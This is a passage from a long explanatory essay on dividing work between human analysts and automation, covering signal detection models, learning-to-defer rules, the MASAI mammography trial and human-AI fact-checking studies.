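Johnson and his co-authors used the method in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest in which teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to cross rough ground, drive a car, attach a hose to a spigot, and turn on a valve. DARPA restricted communication to encourage autonomous solutions. The team accepted the penalty for using more bandwidth so that its operator could stay closely involved.

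Their robot couldn't recognise the hose, so the operator recognised it on the video and dragged a virtual hose over it. The robot used the virtual hose's position to decide where to stand and reach. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the operator saw the virtual hose slide away from the real one on the screen and dragged it back. The operator made 34 such corrections over the five hose runs.

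An early failure during development illustrates the substitution myth. The team recorded a successful sequence of movements for grasping and lifting the hose, then had the robot replay it automatically. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grip, and automating the sequence had removed the point at which the operator had checked it. The team next played the script one step at a time, with a preview of each movement. The operator could now foresee problems but could only respond by aborting and starting a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. Of the 50 scripts in the contest's hose runs, half needed no intervention and eight failed. The team recovered from all eight.

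The team came first among 26 with 52 points out of 60, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39. This is a strong result, but it comes from the winners' own account, and the teams differed in many ways besides their design method. The winners had also worked hard on a reliable walking algorithm. They acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same interface without coactive design.

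### The case for assigning tasks

Defenders of function allocation reply that somebody still has to decide what to automate. De Winter and Dodou find that theories of complementarity offer broad insight into what designers should consider but no basis for deciding whether to automate a given function. They also find such theories hard to test, because they make no definite recommendations that could turn out to be wrong. They cite Gavan Lintern, who replied to Dekker and his colleagues that nobody who abandons function allocation can expect engineers to take them seriously. A 1997 review of practitioners' opinions found that the Fitts list and its variants were still the most widely used technique.

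The robotics contest supports this reply. Johnson and his co-authors left hose recognition to the operator because it was easy for a person and they believed no algorithm they could write would ever be as reliable. They gave balance to the robot because an operator working with a half-second delay can do little to keep it upright. Both decisions relied on comparing abilities item by item, much as the Fitts list does, and the one about the hose depended on the state of computer vision in 2013. The coloured ratings resemble the 1-to-9 scores that Wylie and colleagues gave to surveillance tasks in 1975. Allen and Kessel's principle that responsibility should match ability also requires a measure of the machine's ability.

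Interdependence analysis still shows how the operator and the robot can help each other, which a list leaves out. Neither could position the robot's hand reliably for a grasp, so the team let both try and let each help the other. A rule that gives each task to whoever does it better would have assigned the job to only one of them. The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands by dragging virtual arms on the screen. A strict allocation would have dropped the older method of moving each joint separately, and without it the team would have failed three of its five hose runs.

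De Winter and Dodou also think the critics have been unfair to Fitts and his co-authors. The 1951 report warned against assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they broke down. It predicted that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose some manual skill, and it recommended active roles for operators to keep them alert. Dekker and Woods made similar arguments half a century later. Fitts came to regret the list, calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

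But their defence answers only part of the criticism. They treat the list as a scientific theory that explains which functions engineers have already automated, and they say it isn't meant to guide engineering decisions. The critics object mainly to its use as a guide. The list could describe past automation accurately and still be a poor way to design the next imagery cell.

### A controlled test with coloured blocks

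The joint-design view also has some experimental support. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested what happens when designers make a machine more autonomous without helping people keep track of it. At Delft University of Technology, 24 participants each played a computer game with a software partner, collecting coloured blocks from nine rooms and delivering them in a set order. The players couldn't see each other, and each could see only the blocks in the room they were in. The software partner made no mistakes in its assigned task, but it reported only when it had finished.

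Every participant played at four levels of autonomy. At the first level, they ordered each of the partner's movements separately. At the second, one command covered several movements. At the third, they could tell the partner to find a colour and let it choose which rooms to search. At the fourth, the partner did everything by itself after a single command.

As autonomy rose, participants found the partner easier to manage but harder to follow. At the fourth level, the two players sometimes wasted effort by carrying blocks of the same colour, and the partner blocked the human player's way into rooms significantly more often. Participants lost only ten blocks in the whole experiment, five at the fourth level and three at the first. In *RT4T*, a later account of the same experiment, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues report that 63 per cent of participants thought the third level had produced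 the best team performance, while 17 per cent chose the fourth.

The evidence on speed is much weaker. Average completion times followed the predicted pattern, improving with autonomy up to a point and then getting worse, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues also point out that 20 of the 24 participants (83 per cent) were not fastest at the highest level, but with four levels, chance alone would give 18 (75 per cent).

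The experiment supports the claim that a capable but opaque partner causes coordination errors, but it does not show that such a partner slows the team down. It also did not measure the benefit of joint design, because no condition included a partner that reported what it had seen or was about to do. The partner never misidentified a block, so participants never had to judge whether it was right, which is most of what an analyst does with a cue.

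## The view that both should judge every image and their judgments be combined

An analyst who decides whether a cue is right is judging a patch that the software has already scored. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed the same arrangement in automated factories, airliner flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where an alarm and an operator monitor one process. They modelled the two as noisy channels whose errors partly coincide. On this model, the software and the analyst each provide a measurement of the same patch, and there is no obvious reason to take only the software's for most patches.

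Some researchers therefore favour having the person and the software both judge every image, with a rule to combine their judgments. Two imperfect observers can be more accurate together than the better one alone if they make mistakes on different images. The software may mistake a shed with a truck-like outline for a truck, while an analyst notices the chimney. The analyst may miss a truck under netting that the software detects from its heat. The gain depends on how often both make the same mistake and on how the rule combines their judgments. The analyst also has to spend much more time looking at images.

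### Both must agree, or either may report

The simplest rules use yes-or-no judgments. Under a serial rule, a patch counts as a target only if both observers report it. Under a parallel rule, it counts if either does. With independent errors, the rates under the serial rule multiply, as they did for two filters in a row. Under the parallel rule, the misses multiply instead:

- hit rate = 1 − (1 − H₁)(1 − H₂)
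- false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)

In the 10,000-patch survey, the software marks 18 of the 20 targets and about 200 empty patches. If the analyst opens only the marked patches, and accepts 95 per cent of the true cues and 5 per cent of the false ones, the joint hit rate is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or about 17 targets, and only about 10 false alarms remain. The hit rate can't rise above 0.90, however skilled the analyst is, because two targets are in patches nobody opens.

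If the analyst also searches all 10,000 patches, accepting 5 per cent of the empty ones would produce about 500 false alarms, so the analyst has to be stricter. With the same d′ of about 3.3, an analyst could find 70 per cent of the targets while reporting 0.28 per cent of the empty patches, which is 28 false alarms. If either party may report a target, the two together miss only the targets that both miss, which is 0.10 × 0.30 = 3 per cent, so the joint hit rate is 0.97. Nobody rejects the software's 200 false alarms, however, so the total comes to about 227.

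The figure of 0.97 assumes that the software and the analyst make errors independently. The hit rate would stay at 0.90 if the analyst also missed the two targets that the software misses, and would reach 1 if the analyst found both. The real rate is probably below 0.97, because a small, faint or half-hidden target is hard for any observer. The extra search is also slow. At 1,000 patches an hour, the analyst would need nearly ten hours to search the unmarked patches and would find 1.4 more targets on average.

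Sorkin and Woods also found that the threshold designers usually choose, the best one for the alarm by itself, is not the best for the alarm and the operator together. The survey can illustrate this. Suppose that a missed target does as much harm as 50 false alarms, and that the analyst checks every cue with the 95 and 5 per cent rates above. Counting total harm in units of one false alarm gives:

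| Software's threshold | Harm with software alone | Harm when the analyst checks the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (false-alarm rate 0.002) | 340 | 360 |
| Middle (0.02) | 300 | 155 |
| Loose (0.10) | 1,020 | 120 |

The middle setting is best for the software alone, but the loose one is best for the pair, since the analyst can remove false cues but can't restore missing ones. This holds only if the analyst stays equally careful with nearly five times as many cues. If the analyst slipped to accepting 85 per cent of the true cues and 10 per cent of the false ones, the total would be about 270, and the middle setting would again be better. Sorkin and Woods therefore wanted designers to consider the operator's workload when setting the alarm.

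### A lower criterion after an alarm

The serial rule ignores what the analyst might see in unmarked patches, and the parallel rule ignores the analyst's doubts about marked ones. An analyst who looks at every patch can do better by treating the cue as evidence. A target is more likely after an alarm, so the analyst should accept a patch on weaker evidence then and require stronger evidence when there is no alarm. Robinson and Sorkin proposed this contingent criterion model in 1985. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports that it has become the most common account of how people use yes-or-no aids.

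Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, set out the calculation for a weapon system that classifies targets and leaves the decision to engage to an operator. They express the criterion as a likelihood ratio, β. This is how many times likelier the operator's own evidence must be on a target than on a non-target before the operator should report one. The best value is

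β = (1 − p)/p × cost ratio

where p is the probability of a target given the software's output. The cost ratio compares what is at stake on a non-target (the difference in value between a correct rejection and a false alarm) with what is at stake on a target (the difference between a hit and a miss).

In the survey, the odds against a target are about 11 to 1 after a cue and about 4,900 to 1 without one. If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, β equals these odds in each case. Giving misses more weight lowers both values of β by the same factor, so the second is always about 440 times the first. The two criteria are ln(440)/d′ apart on the analyst's scale of evidence, or about 1.85 standard deviations for an analyst with a d′ of 3.3.

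An analyst who accepts 95 per cent of the targets and 5 per cent of the clutter in marked patches is behaving as if a miss were 11 times as bad as a false alarm. To be consistent, the same analyst should be so strict with unmarked patches as to accept only 42 per cent of the targets there and about one empty patch in 4,000. The rules compare as follows, assuming independent errors:

| Rule | Patches the analyst opens | Average targets found, of 20 | False alarms |
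|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 18 | 200 |
| Analyst alone, strict | 10,000 | 14 | 28 |
| Serial | 218 | 17.1 | 10 |
| Parallel | 10,000 | 19.4 | 227 |
| Two criteria, finding 70% of targets after silence | 10,000 | 18.5 | 37 |
| Two criteria, best spacing | 10,000 | 17.9 | 12 |

The rule in the last row is the best at that ratio of costs, but it finds less than one more target than the serial rule and requires nearly ten hours of looking. When targets are this rare and the software is this good, opening every patch makes sense only if missing a target is very serious or the analyst has time to spare. The case for overlapping work is much stronger when targets are common, when the software misses many of them, or when there are few enough images for a person to look at all of them anyway.

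Douer and Meyer also used the rule to calculate how much an operator's decision affects the outcome. They measured what share of the uncertainty about whether the system will engage an object remains once the machine's classification is known. If none remains, the operator always does what the classification implies. For a perfectly rational operator, the share fell below 20 per cent when the machine's d′ was more than double the operator's, and close to zero when it was more than triple. An operator who correctly uses the advice of a much better machine may therefore almost never overrule it, despite having full authority to do so.

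### Adding up graded evidence

A yes-or-no cue hides how strong the evidence was. The analyst sees the same box whether the software's score only just passed the threshold or far exceeded it. If the software passes on its score and the person gives a rating instead of a verdict, a rule can add the two, giving each a weight that reflects its owner's sensitivity. With independent errors and bell-curve evidence, the best achievable result is

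joint d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²)

For observers with a d′ of 1 and 2, this gives a joint d′ of 2.24. On a test where half the images contain targets, the better observer alone would be right 84 per cent of the time and the pair 87 per cent. Part of that gain is lost if the aid answers only yes or no. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives an approximation by Meyer and Kuchar that subtracts 0.3·d₁·d₂ under the square root, which lowers the joint d′ to 2.10 even if the person chooses both criteria perfectly.

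Graded evidence would greatly help the survey's analyst, whose d′ nearly equals the software's. Their joint d′ could reach about 4.7, where a hit rate of 0.97 would come with about 25 false alarms, compared with 227 under the parallel rule.

Everything so far has depended on independent errors. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, examined how an ideal group's performance changes with the correlation between its members' observations. For two observers whose errors have correlation r, the best result is

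joint d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²)

| Error correlation r | Joint d′ for observers of 2 and 1 | Joint d′ for observers of 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 2.83 |
| 0.25 | 2.07 | 2.53 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 2.11 |

At r = 0.5, the weaker of the unequal observers adds nothing. This happens whenever r equals the ratio of the two sensitivities, here 1 to 2. Suppose that evidence comes in independent pieces, each worth a d′ of 1, so that four pieces together give a d′ of √4 = 2. If the software has four pieces and the analyst has only one of the same four, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the analyst has no evidence that the software lacks.

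The recovery at r = 0.8 is mathematically real but of little practical use. When errors are that similar, the best rule gives the weaker observer a negative weight, using that observer's response to estimate the shared error and subtract it. An analyst's confidence that a patch contains a target would then count slightly against that conclusion. Few analysts would accept this, and the rule would work only with a very accurate estimate of r.

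For imagery, r is unlikely to be zero. Two observers of the same image face the same blur, haze and obstructions, and a network trained on analysts' labels may have learned some of their mistakes. Douer and Meyer's weapon model avoids the problem by assuming that the person and the machine observe uncorrelated properties, such as an object's optical and electromagnetic signatures. Designers could therefore give the analyst a different sensor's view where one exists. To measure r, an evaluator can have both parties score images whose contents are known, then correlate the scores separately for targets and for empty patches. A single correlation across all the images would be high merely because both parties are usually right.

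### When the weaker observer does harm

The square-root formula never puts the pair below its better member, because the rule can always give the other a tiny weight. People who confer don't necessarily weight each other that way. If a rule gives both parties' standardised evidence the same weight, and their errors are independent, the result is

joint d′ = (d₁ + d₂)/√2

Weighting two observers' judgments equally gives a higher d′ than the better observer's alone only if the weaker observer's d′ is more than √2 − 1, or about 0.41, of the stronger's. Observers with d′ values of 1 and 2 still gain slightly, reaching 2.12 together. But the survey's software had a d′ of 3.3, so an equally weighted analyst would need a d′ of about 1.4 to improve the result, compared with about 1 for the radiologists who looked at mammograms for two seconds.

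Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, found that pairs of people behave much as the equal-weight formula predicts. Two partners saw two displays for 85 milliseconds each and had to pick the one in which a striped patch had slightly higher contrast. Each chose privately, and if they disagreed, they talked until they settled on an answer. Fifteen pairs with similar eyesight significantly outperformed their better members. The researchers then secretly added visual noise to one partner's screen on some trials, and the gain disappeared. In most cases where the weaker partner had less than 40 per cent of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair did worse than the stronger partner alone.

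Two further experiments showed that pairs needed to share how sure they were on each trial in order to gain from working together. When partners could exchange only their choices, they did no better than the better partner, even though they learned after each trial who had been right. Pairs who could talk still gained without ever learning the right answer.

In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012) suggest that the harm arises because a person communicates confidence as a single quantity, the strength of an impression divided by the noise in it. The listener can't separate the two, and so can't distinguish a poor observer's strong impression from a good observer's weaker one. Software can avoid this ambiguity by displaying its score for a patch together with its measured record on similar patches, which is the information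 an analyst would need to weight the score properly.

### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley tested whether people use such information. In three experiments with 113 participants, mostly students, each person judged whether blue or orange was the more common colour in images of random dots. The more common colour made up about 52 per cent of the dots. A simulated aid with a d′ of 3 gave its answer before each image appeared, and the researchers told participants that it was right 93 per cent of the time. In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence.

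Participants were right about 84 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the aid, but they would have done better by copying the aid every time. Across the three experiments, the aid raised d′ by 0.54, but aided d′ was still 0.29 below what participants would have achieved by always following the better party, and 1.00 below the optimum for graded evidence. Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, describes a standard measure of efficiency, which is the squared ratio of observed d′ to ideal d′. By that measure, an aided d′ of roughly 2.7 against an ideal of 3.7 gives an efficiency of just over one half.

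The participants used two criteria but moved them only about half as far as they should have. On a scale where zero is neutral, the best criteria were −1.19 after the aid reported orange and +1.19 after it reported blue. The participants' criteria averaged −0.54 and +0.60. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls this strategy "sluggish". People who received a numerical strength rating with the colour did not gain detectably more than those who received only the colour. Awarding points for correct answers did not clearly help either.

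Another account, in which participants who disagree with the aid give way on a fixed proportion of trials however confident they are, fitted the results about equally well. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the sluggish criterion because the alternative fits only if people's proportions span the whole range from never giving way to always doing so. The difference matters for an imagery cell because an analyst with a sluggish criterion overrules the software mainly when the analyst's own evidence is strong, which is when overruling is most often right. An analyst who gives way at random is as likely to overrule it on weak evidence as on strong.

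The conditions in these experiments favoured overlapping work in one way, because the computer drew the aid's evidence at random. This made the aid's errors independent of the participant's, which is rare with real images. But the participants also had only the dots to go on, which put overlapping work at a disadvantage, since an analyst who knows the area may have other good reasons to resist a cue.

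The shortfall grows as aids improve. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60, 85 and 96 per cent of the time. People used the 60 per cent aid almost optimally, because the best strategy was to mostly ignore it, but they used the two better aids very inefficiently. *Leaving money on the table* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 127 people, who fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and the task hardest. People do not increase their reliance enough when an aid improves or when they need it more. An imagery cell that installs better software may therefore improve less than the formulas predict, unless something else about the analysts' work also changes.

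### Counting the same evidence twice

People can waste an aid by underusing it, or by treating its answer as independent support for what they already believe when both rest on the same evidence. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) modeled the second mistake in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* to explain why findings on AI assistance range from large gains to a meta-analysis in which human-AI teams did worse on average.

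The model represents knowledge as separate pieces of evidence, each held by the person, the AI, or both. Overlap is the share of the AI's pieces that the person already has. A person who understands the overlap and weights the AI correctly never does worse with the AI than alone. A person who ignores the overlap treats all the AI's evidence as new and so counts the shared pieces twice. This can do harm once overlap exceeds one half if the person trusts the AI fully, or three quarters if they trust it half as much. Some distrust therefore protects people who don't notice the overlap.

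This is how a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. Take a person who is right 76.0 per cent of the time, fully trusts the AI and ignores an overlap of 0.9. The model's formula gives these results:

| AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|
| 55% | 75.8% |
| 65% | 75.1% |
| 74% | 76.0% |
| 77% | 77% |

The second AI is ten points more accurate than the first, but replacing the first with the second makes the team 0.7 points less accurate. The better AI has more evidence, but nearly all of it is evidence that the person already has and will count twice. The team's accuracy recovers only when the AI is almost as accurate as the person, and with a little more improvement the AI alone is more accurate than the team. At an overlap of 0.3, by contrast, the team is more accurate than either member until the AI alone is right about 86 per cent of the time. The harm in this example is small,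 at most about one percentage point. The more serious consequence of high overlap is that the team is useful over only a narrow range of AI accuracy.

The harm has also so far appeared only in the model. Kong and colleagues applied the model to 2,199 answers from 315 workers in ChatBench, a study in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two AI models. Accuracy rose from 61 per cent alone to 82 per cent with AI. The estimated overlap was low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and the data ruled out the possibility that workers ignored overlap completely. Their main error was distrusting the AI, as they gave its evidence only a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved.

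That agrees with the dot experiments on the direction of the error, and the loss of accuracy again depended on the quality of the aid. GPT-4o was right 88.4 per cent of the time alone and 85.1 per cent with a worker making the final choice. Llama was right 78.7 per cent of the time alone and 79.5 per cent with a worker. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026. Exam questions also differ importantly from images, because workers and an AI may reach an answer by different routes, while an analyst and a detector start from the same pixels. Overlap in the study varied even between subjects, from about 0.20 in mathematics to almost none in moral reasoning, so an imagery cell would have to measure its own overlap.

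### Who should do the combining

If people combine evidence poorly, a computer could do it for them. The analyst would rate each patch before seeing the software's score, and a formula would then weight the two ratings by each one's past accuracy and by how strongly their errors correlate. The best results in the San Diego Bay mine study came from a rule of this kind, which combined image measurements with viewers' brain responses.

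Kong and colleagues simulated such a rule for the questions on which a worker and the AI disagreed. It chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92 per cent of disagreements, while the workers had done so in 70 per cent. It raised the team's accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 per cent, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the workers having read the AI's answers and being able to tell when the reasoning was bad, which the rule couldn't take into account.

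A less drastic option is to leave the decision with the person and help them weigh the information. McCarley, Knight and Fletcher (2024), in *Decision support improves information integration and criterion placement*, tested this on a task modelled on identifying military contacts, where operators have to combine several pieces of information and allow for how common each kind of contact is. The decision aid improved both. Leaving the decision with the person also lets them use knowledge that a formula may have no input for. A weighted sum can include an analyst's rating of four out of five, but not the analyst's knowledge that the road has been closed since Tuesday, unless somebody has already added an input for it.

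## The view that a rule should decide who handles each image

Having the analyst judge every patch in the 10,000-patch survey takes nearly ten hours, no matter who combines the analyst's judgments with the software's. Deferral avoids most of that work by assigning each decision to either the software or the analyst. The software examines every image and estimates how likely it is to contain a target. It then compares the expected loss from its own best answer with the expected loss from the analyst's answer. If its own is lower, its answer stands and the analyst never sees the image. Otherwise, the analyst decides.

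Deferral differs from having an analyst check the software's cues. The software reports the most obvious targets and rules out the patches that are most clearly empty by itself, so the analyst sees only the cases in between.

### The rule and its costs

Let p be the probability that a patch holds a target, given everything the software has measured. A miss costs a, a false alarm costs b, and each look by a person costs t. The person has a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F. The expected costs are then

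- if the software decides: the smaller of p·a (it reports nothing) and (1 − p)·b (it reports a target)
- if the person decides: t + p·(1 − H)·a + (1 − p)·F·b

The software defers when the second cost is lower. Suppose, as before, that a miss does as much harm as 50 false alarms, and that the analyst accepts 95 per cent of targets and 5 per cent of empty patches. If each look costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, four patches would come out like this:

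| Probability of a target | Cost if software decides | Cost if analyst decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.15 | Software clears the patch |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.20 | Analyst decides |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.40 | Analyst decides |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.62 | Software reports a target |

With these values, the analyst gets every patch whose probability of containing a target is between about 0.3 and 25 per cent. Above that range, the software reports a target without consulting the analyst, even at odds of nearly three to one against, because a miss is so harmful here that the analyst's occasional rejection of a real target would do more harm than the extra false alarms. If a false alarm were as harmful as a miss, the upper limit would rise to about 95 per cent.

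If the bell-curve assumption holds, the analyst would open about 356 patches across the whole survey, and the software would report another 18 without review, 11 of them correctly. Total harm, including the analyst's time, would be about 142 units, compared with 165 if the analyst also checked those 18. That saving depends on the assumption that the analyst rejects one in 20 real targets, however obvious they are. Few analysts would reject an obvious tank, so the real saving is probably smaller. Seven unchecked false reports would also be unacceptable in a targeting cell.

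### Learning from the person's errors

The simplest version of deferral uses only the software's confidence score. Engineers set two thresholds, and images that score between them go to a person. Machine-learning researchers call this rejection learning, and it assumes the same penalty for every image passed on.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that a confidence threshold ignores who receives the case. Their example is a program that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. A threshold would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should answer despite its uncertainty. Their alternative, learning to defer, replaces the fixed penalty for deferring with the person's expected loss on that case. They proved that the two methods are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case. Records of an analyst's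 errors are therefore useful only if the analyst is better at some images than others.

Suppose the software has low confidence on both small boats and netted vehicles, and an analyst has a good record on netted vehicles but a poor one on small boats. A confidence threshold would send the analyst both, while a system trained on the analyst's record would send only the netted vehicles and leave the boats to the software.

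Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the best rule for the case where all mistakes cost the same and looking is free. The system should defer image x when

P(M = Y | x) ≥ max P(Y = y | x)

Here Y is the true label and M is the person's answer, so the left side is the chance that the person is right. The right side is the probability of the most likely label, which is the software's chance of being right if it gives that label. To learn the rule, the system needs past images with both their true labels and the person's answers. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of labels. For each image, training raises the network's output for the true label, and also for "defer" if the person was right.

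An engineer could instead train one model to classify images and another to predict the person's errors, then compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the classifier is too simple to learn everything. In their example, the person makes no errors on the larger of two groups of cases. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and does poorly on each, while one trained together with the deferral rule can be fitted to the smaller group, where the person does make errors.

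A learned rule can also benefit from information that the software doesn't receive. An analyst who knows which roads are closed will have a better record on road scenes, and the rule can send road scenes to that analyst without any data on closures. But the record has to be large enough to show such patterns, and much of the early evidence came from simulated experts.

### Referrals that depend on workload

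The rule so far treats H and F as fixed, although an analyst with 15 images to judge in two minutes will make more mistakes than one with six. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, measured this effect and built it into the rule. Their participants watched a simulated radar screen, clicked on objects to see details such as speed and altitude, and followed a decision tree to label each object hostile or non-hostile. Following the tree correctly would give a hit rate of 87 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 4.6 per cent.

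In the first experiment, 28 people worked through 24 two-minute rounds, six each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 objects. The computer labelled any unfinished objects at random. Kaza and colleagues measured both error rates at each load and interpolated between them. A simple model, in which people take 12 seconds per object and so can finish ten before the rest are labelled at random, came within 0.1 of the measured rates. At 15 objects, this model gives a hit rate of about 75 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 20 per cent. The software in the second experiment, which used a cruder decision tree, had rates of 81 and 18 per cent. An operator who clearly outperforms the software at a light load would therefore do slightly worse than it with 15 objects.

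The policy gives each object a referral index, R(p, w), which is the expected cost if the software decides minus the expected cost if an operator handling w objects decides. For each possible load w, the computer adds up the w highest indices. It then chooses the load with the largest total and refers those objects to the operator. Adding one more object can make the operator worse at all the others, so the same object might go to the operator in one batch and stay with the software in another.

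In the second experiment, 15 new participants worked on 12 batches of 30 objects under each of two policies. The baseline, or "blind", policy used the same error rates to set a fixed load of seven objects, which it picked at random. The optimal policy rarely referred more than nine. Each miss carried a penalty of 12 and each false alarm a penalty of 8, and the optimal policy incurred significantly lower penalties than the blind one (p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²).

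That p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Kaza and colleagues excluded anyone who finished less than 55 per cent of the tasks, which left 18 people in the first experiment and 14 in the second. If some of those excluded were overwhelmed, the measured rates understate the effect of load. All the participants also worked from the same 12 batches, so the result gives little indication of how much the advantage would vary with other objects. A policy that picks objects at random is also easy to beat. In simulations, a third policy that fixed the load but chose objects by their indices did almost as well as the optimal one. Most of the benefit in the simulations therefore came from choosing the right cases, and a constant load may be easier on operators.

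### One radiologist or two

The largest trial of routing by score is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish breast-screening trial. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to reading with AI support or to the normal European practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the effects on detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers that a screening missed or came too early to find, and that doctors diagnose before the next screening is due, or within two years if the woman has had her last.

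In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2 per cent of the total. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas after reading the images without them.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
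|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the final result as "fewer missed cancer cases", but the evidence for that is weaker. The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This meets the trial's target of showing that AI support was no more than 20 per cent worse, but doesn't establish that it was better. The rise in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but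 most of it came from the extra cancers found, some of which might never have caused symptoms. Reassuringly, most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and the number of low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not rise.

Deferral probably explains the saved work better than the extra cancers found. Replacing two readers with one gives a cancer fewer chances of being noticed, so the increase more likely came from the scores and marks. Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores, hoping they would be less willing to recall women with low-risk images and more willing to recall those with high-risk ones. This is the two-criteria strategy from signal detection theory. But the radiologists didn't always follow the scores. They were told to recall every woman in the highest-risk 1.2 per cent unless the finding was obviously false, and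 they recalled only 38.9 per cent of them.

MASAI also stopped short of full deferral, because a radiologist read every examination. In interim figures for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group, radiologists found 244 cancers, only six of them in the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7. If software had cleared those examinations without a radiologist, it would have saved three-quarters of the first readings but missed those six cancers, plus any that radiologists would have caught if a low score hadn't reassured them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, cites some direct evidence for going further than MASAI did. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI alone was not inferior to two radiologists at finding cancer (relative detection 0.98). The review advises against averaging that trial with MASAI because they addressed different questions.

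### Checking what an AI has written

Deferral also applies to text, where the "target" is a false statement. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied it as a method for amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems, even systems more capable than the people. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. An AI rater searched the web and gave a verdict 50 times for each sentence. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority.

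The AI rater was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual people recruited online and 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for the human majority. Letting people decide those 280 and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. People improved the result despite being less accurate overall, because they decided only the sentences that, as a group, they judged more accurately than the AI.

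Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of helping people with the low-confidence sentences. They measured over-reliance by checking whether people who saw the AI's output did worse than unaided people on sentences the AI got wrong.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
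| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Two opposing AI arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding a confidence score to the verdict didn't prevent over-reliance. The AI was wrong in about 40 per cent of the test cases, so its conclusions were unusually likely to mislead, while the sources it had found could still be useful. For an imagery analyst, the equivalent might be a close-up of the patch and earlier pictures of the same place, without the software's label.

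With quotations and majority voting, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent. Practice may explain part of that gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, practised people without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3 per cent. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The threshold of 0.62 may also inflate the results, because Jain and colleagues chose it using the same sentences they measured accuracy on.

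### What deferral does to the person's work

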